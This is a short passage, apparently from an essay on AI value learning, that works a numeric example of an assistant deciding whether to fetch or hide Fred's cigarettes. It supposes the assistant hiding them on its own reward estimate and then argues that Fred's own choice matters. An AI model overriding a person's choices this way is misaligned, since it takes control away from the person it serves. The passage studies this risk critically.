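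Suppose fetching Fred a cigarette is worth −10 on the first view and 5 on the second. The weighted average is −4, so the assistant should leave him to fetch his own. But if hiding his cigarettes is worth 10 on the first view and −5 on the second, the weighted average is 4, and the assistant should hide them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a helper that thinks it knows someone's reward, and regards their choices as mistakes, has a reason to take those choices away. Many people would object to hiding the cigarettes even if they agreed with every number. To respect that objection, the assistant needs another normative assumption, that it matters whether Fred makes the decision himself.
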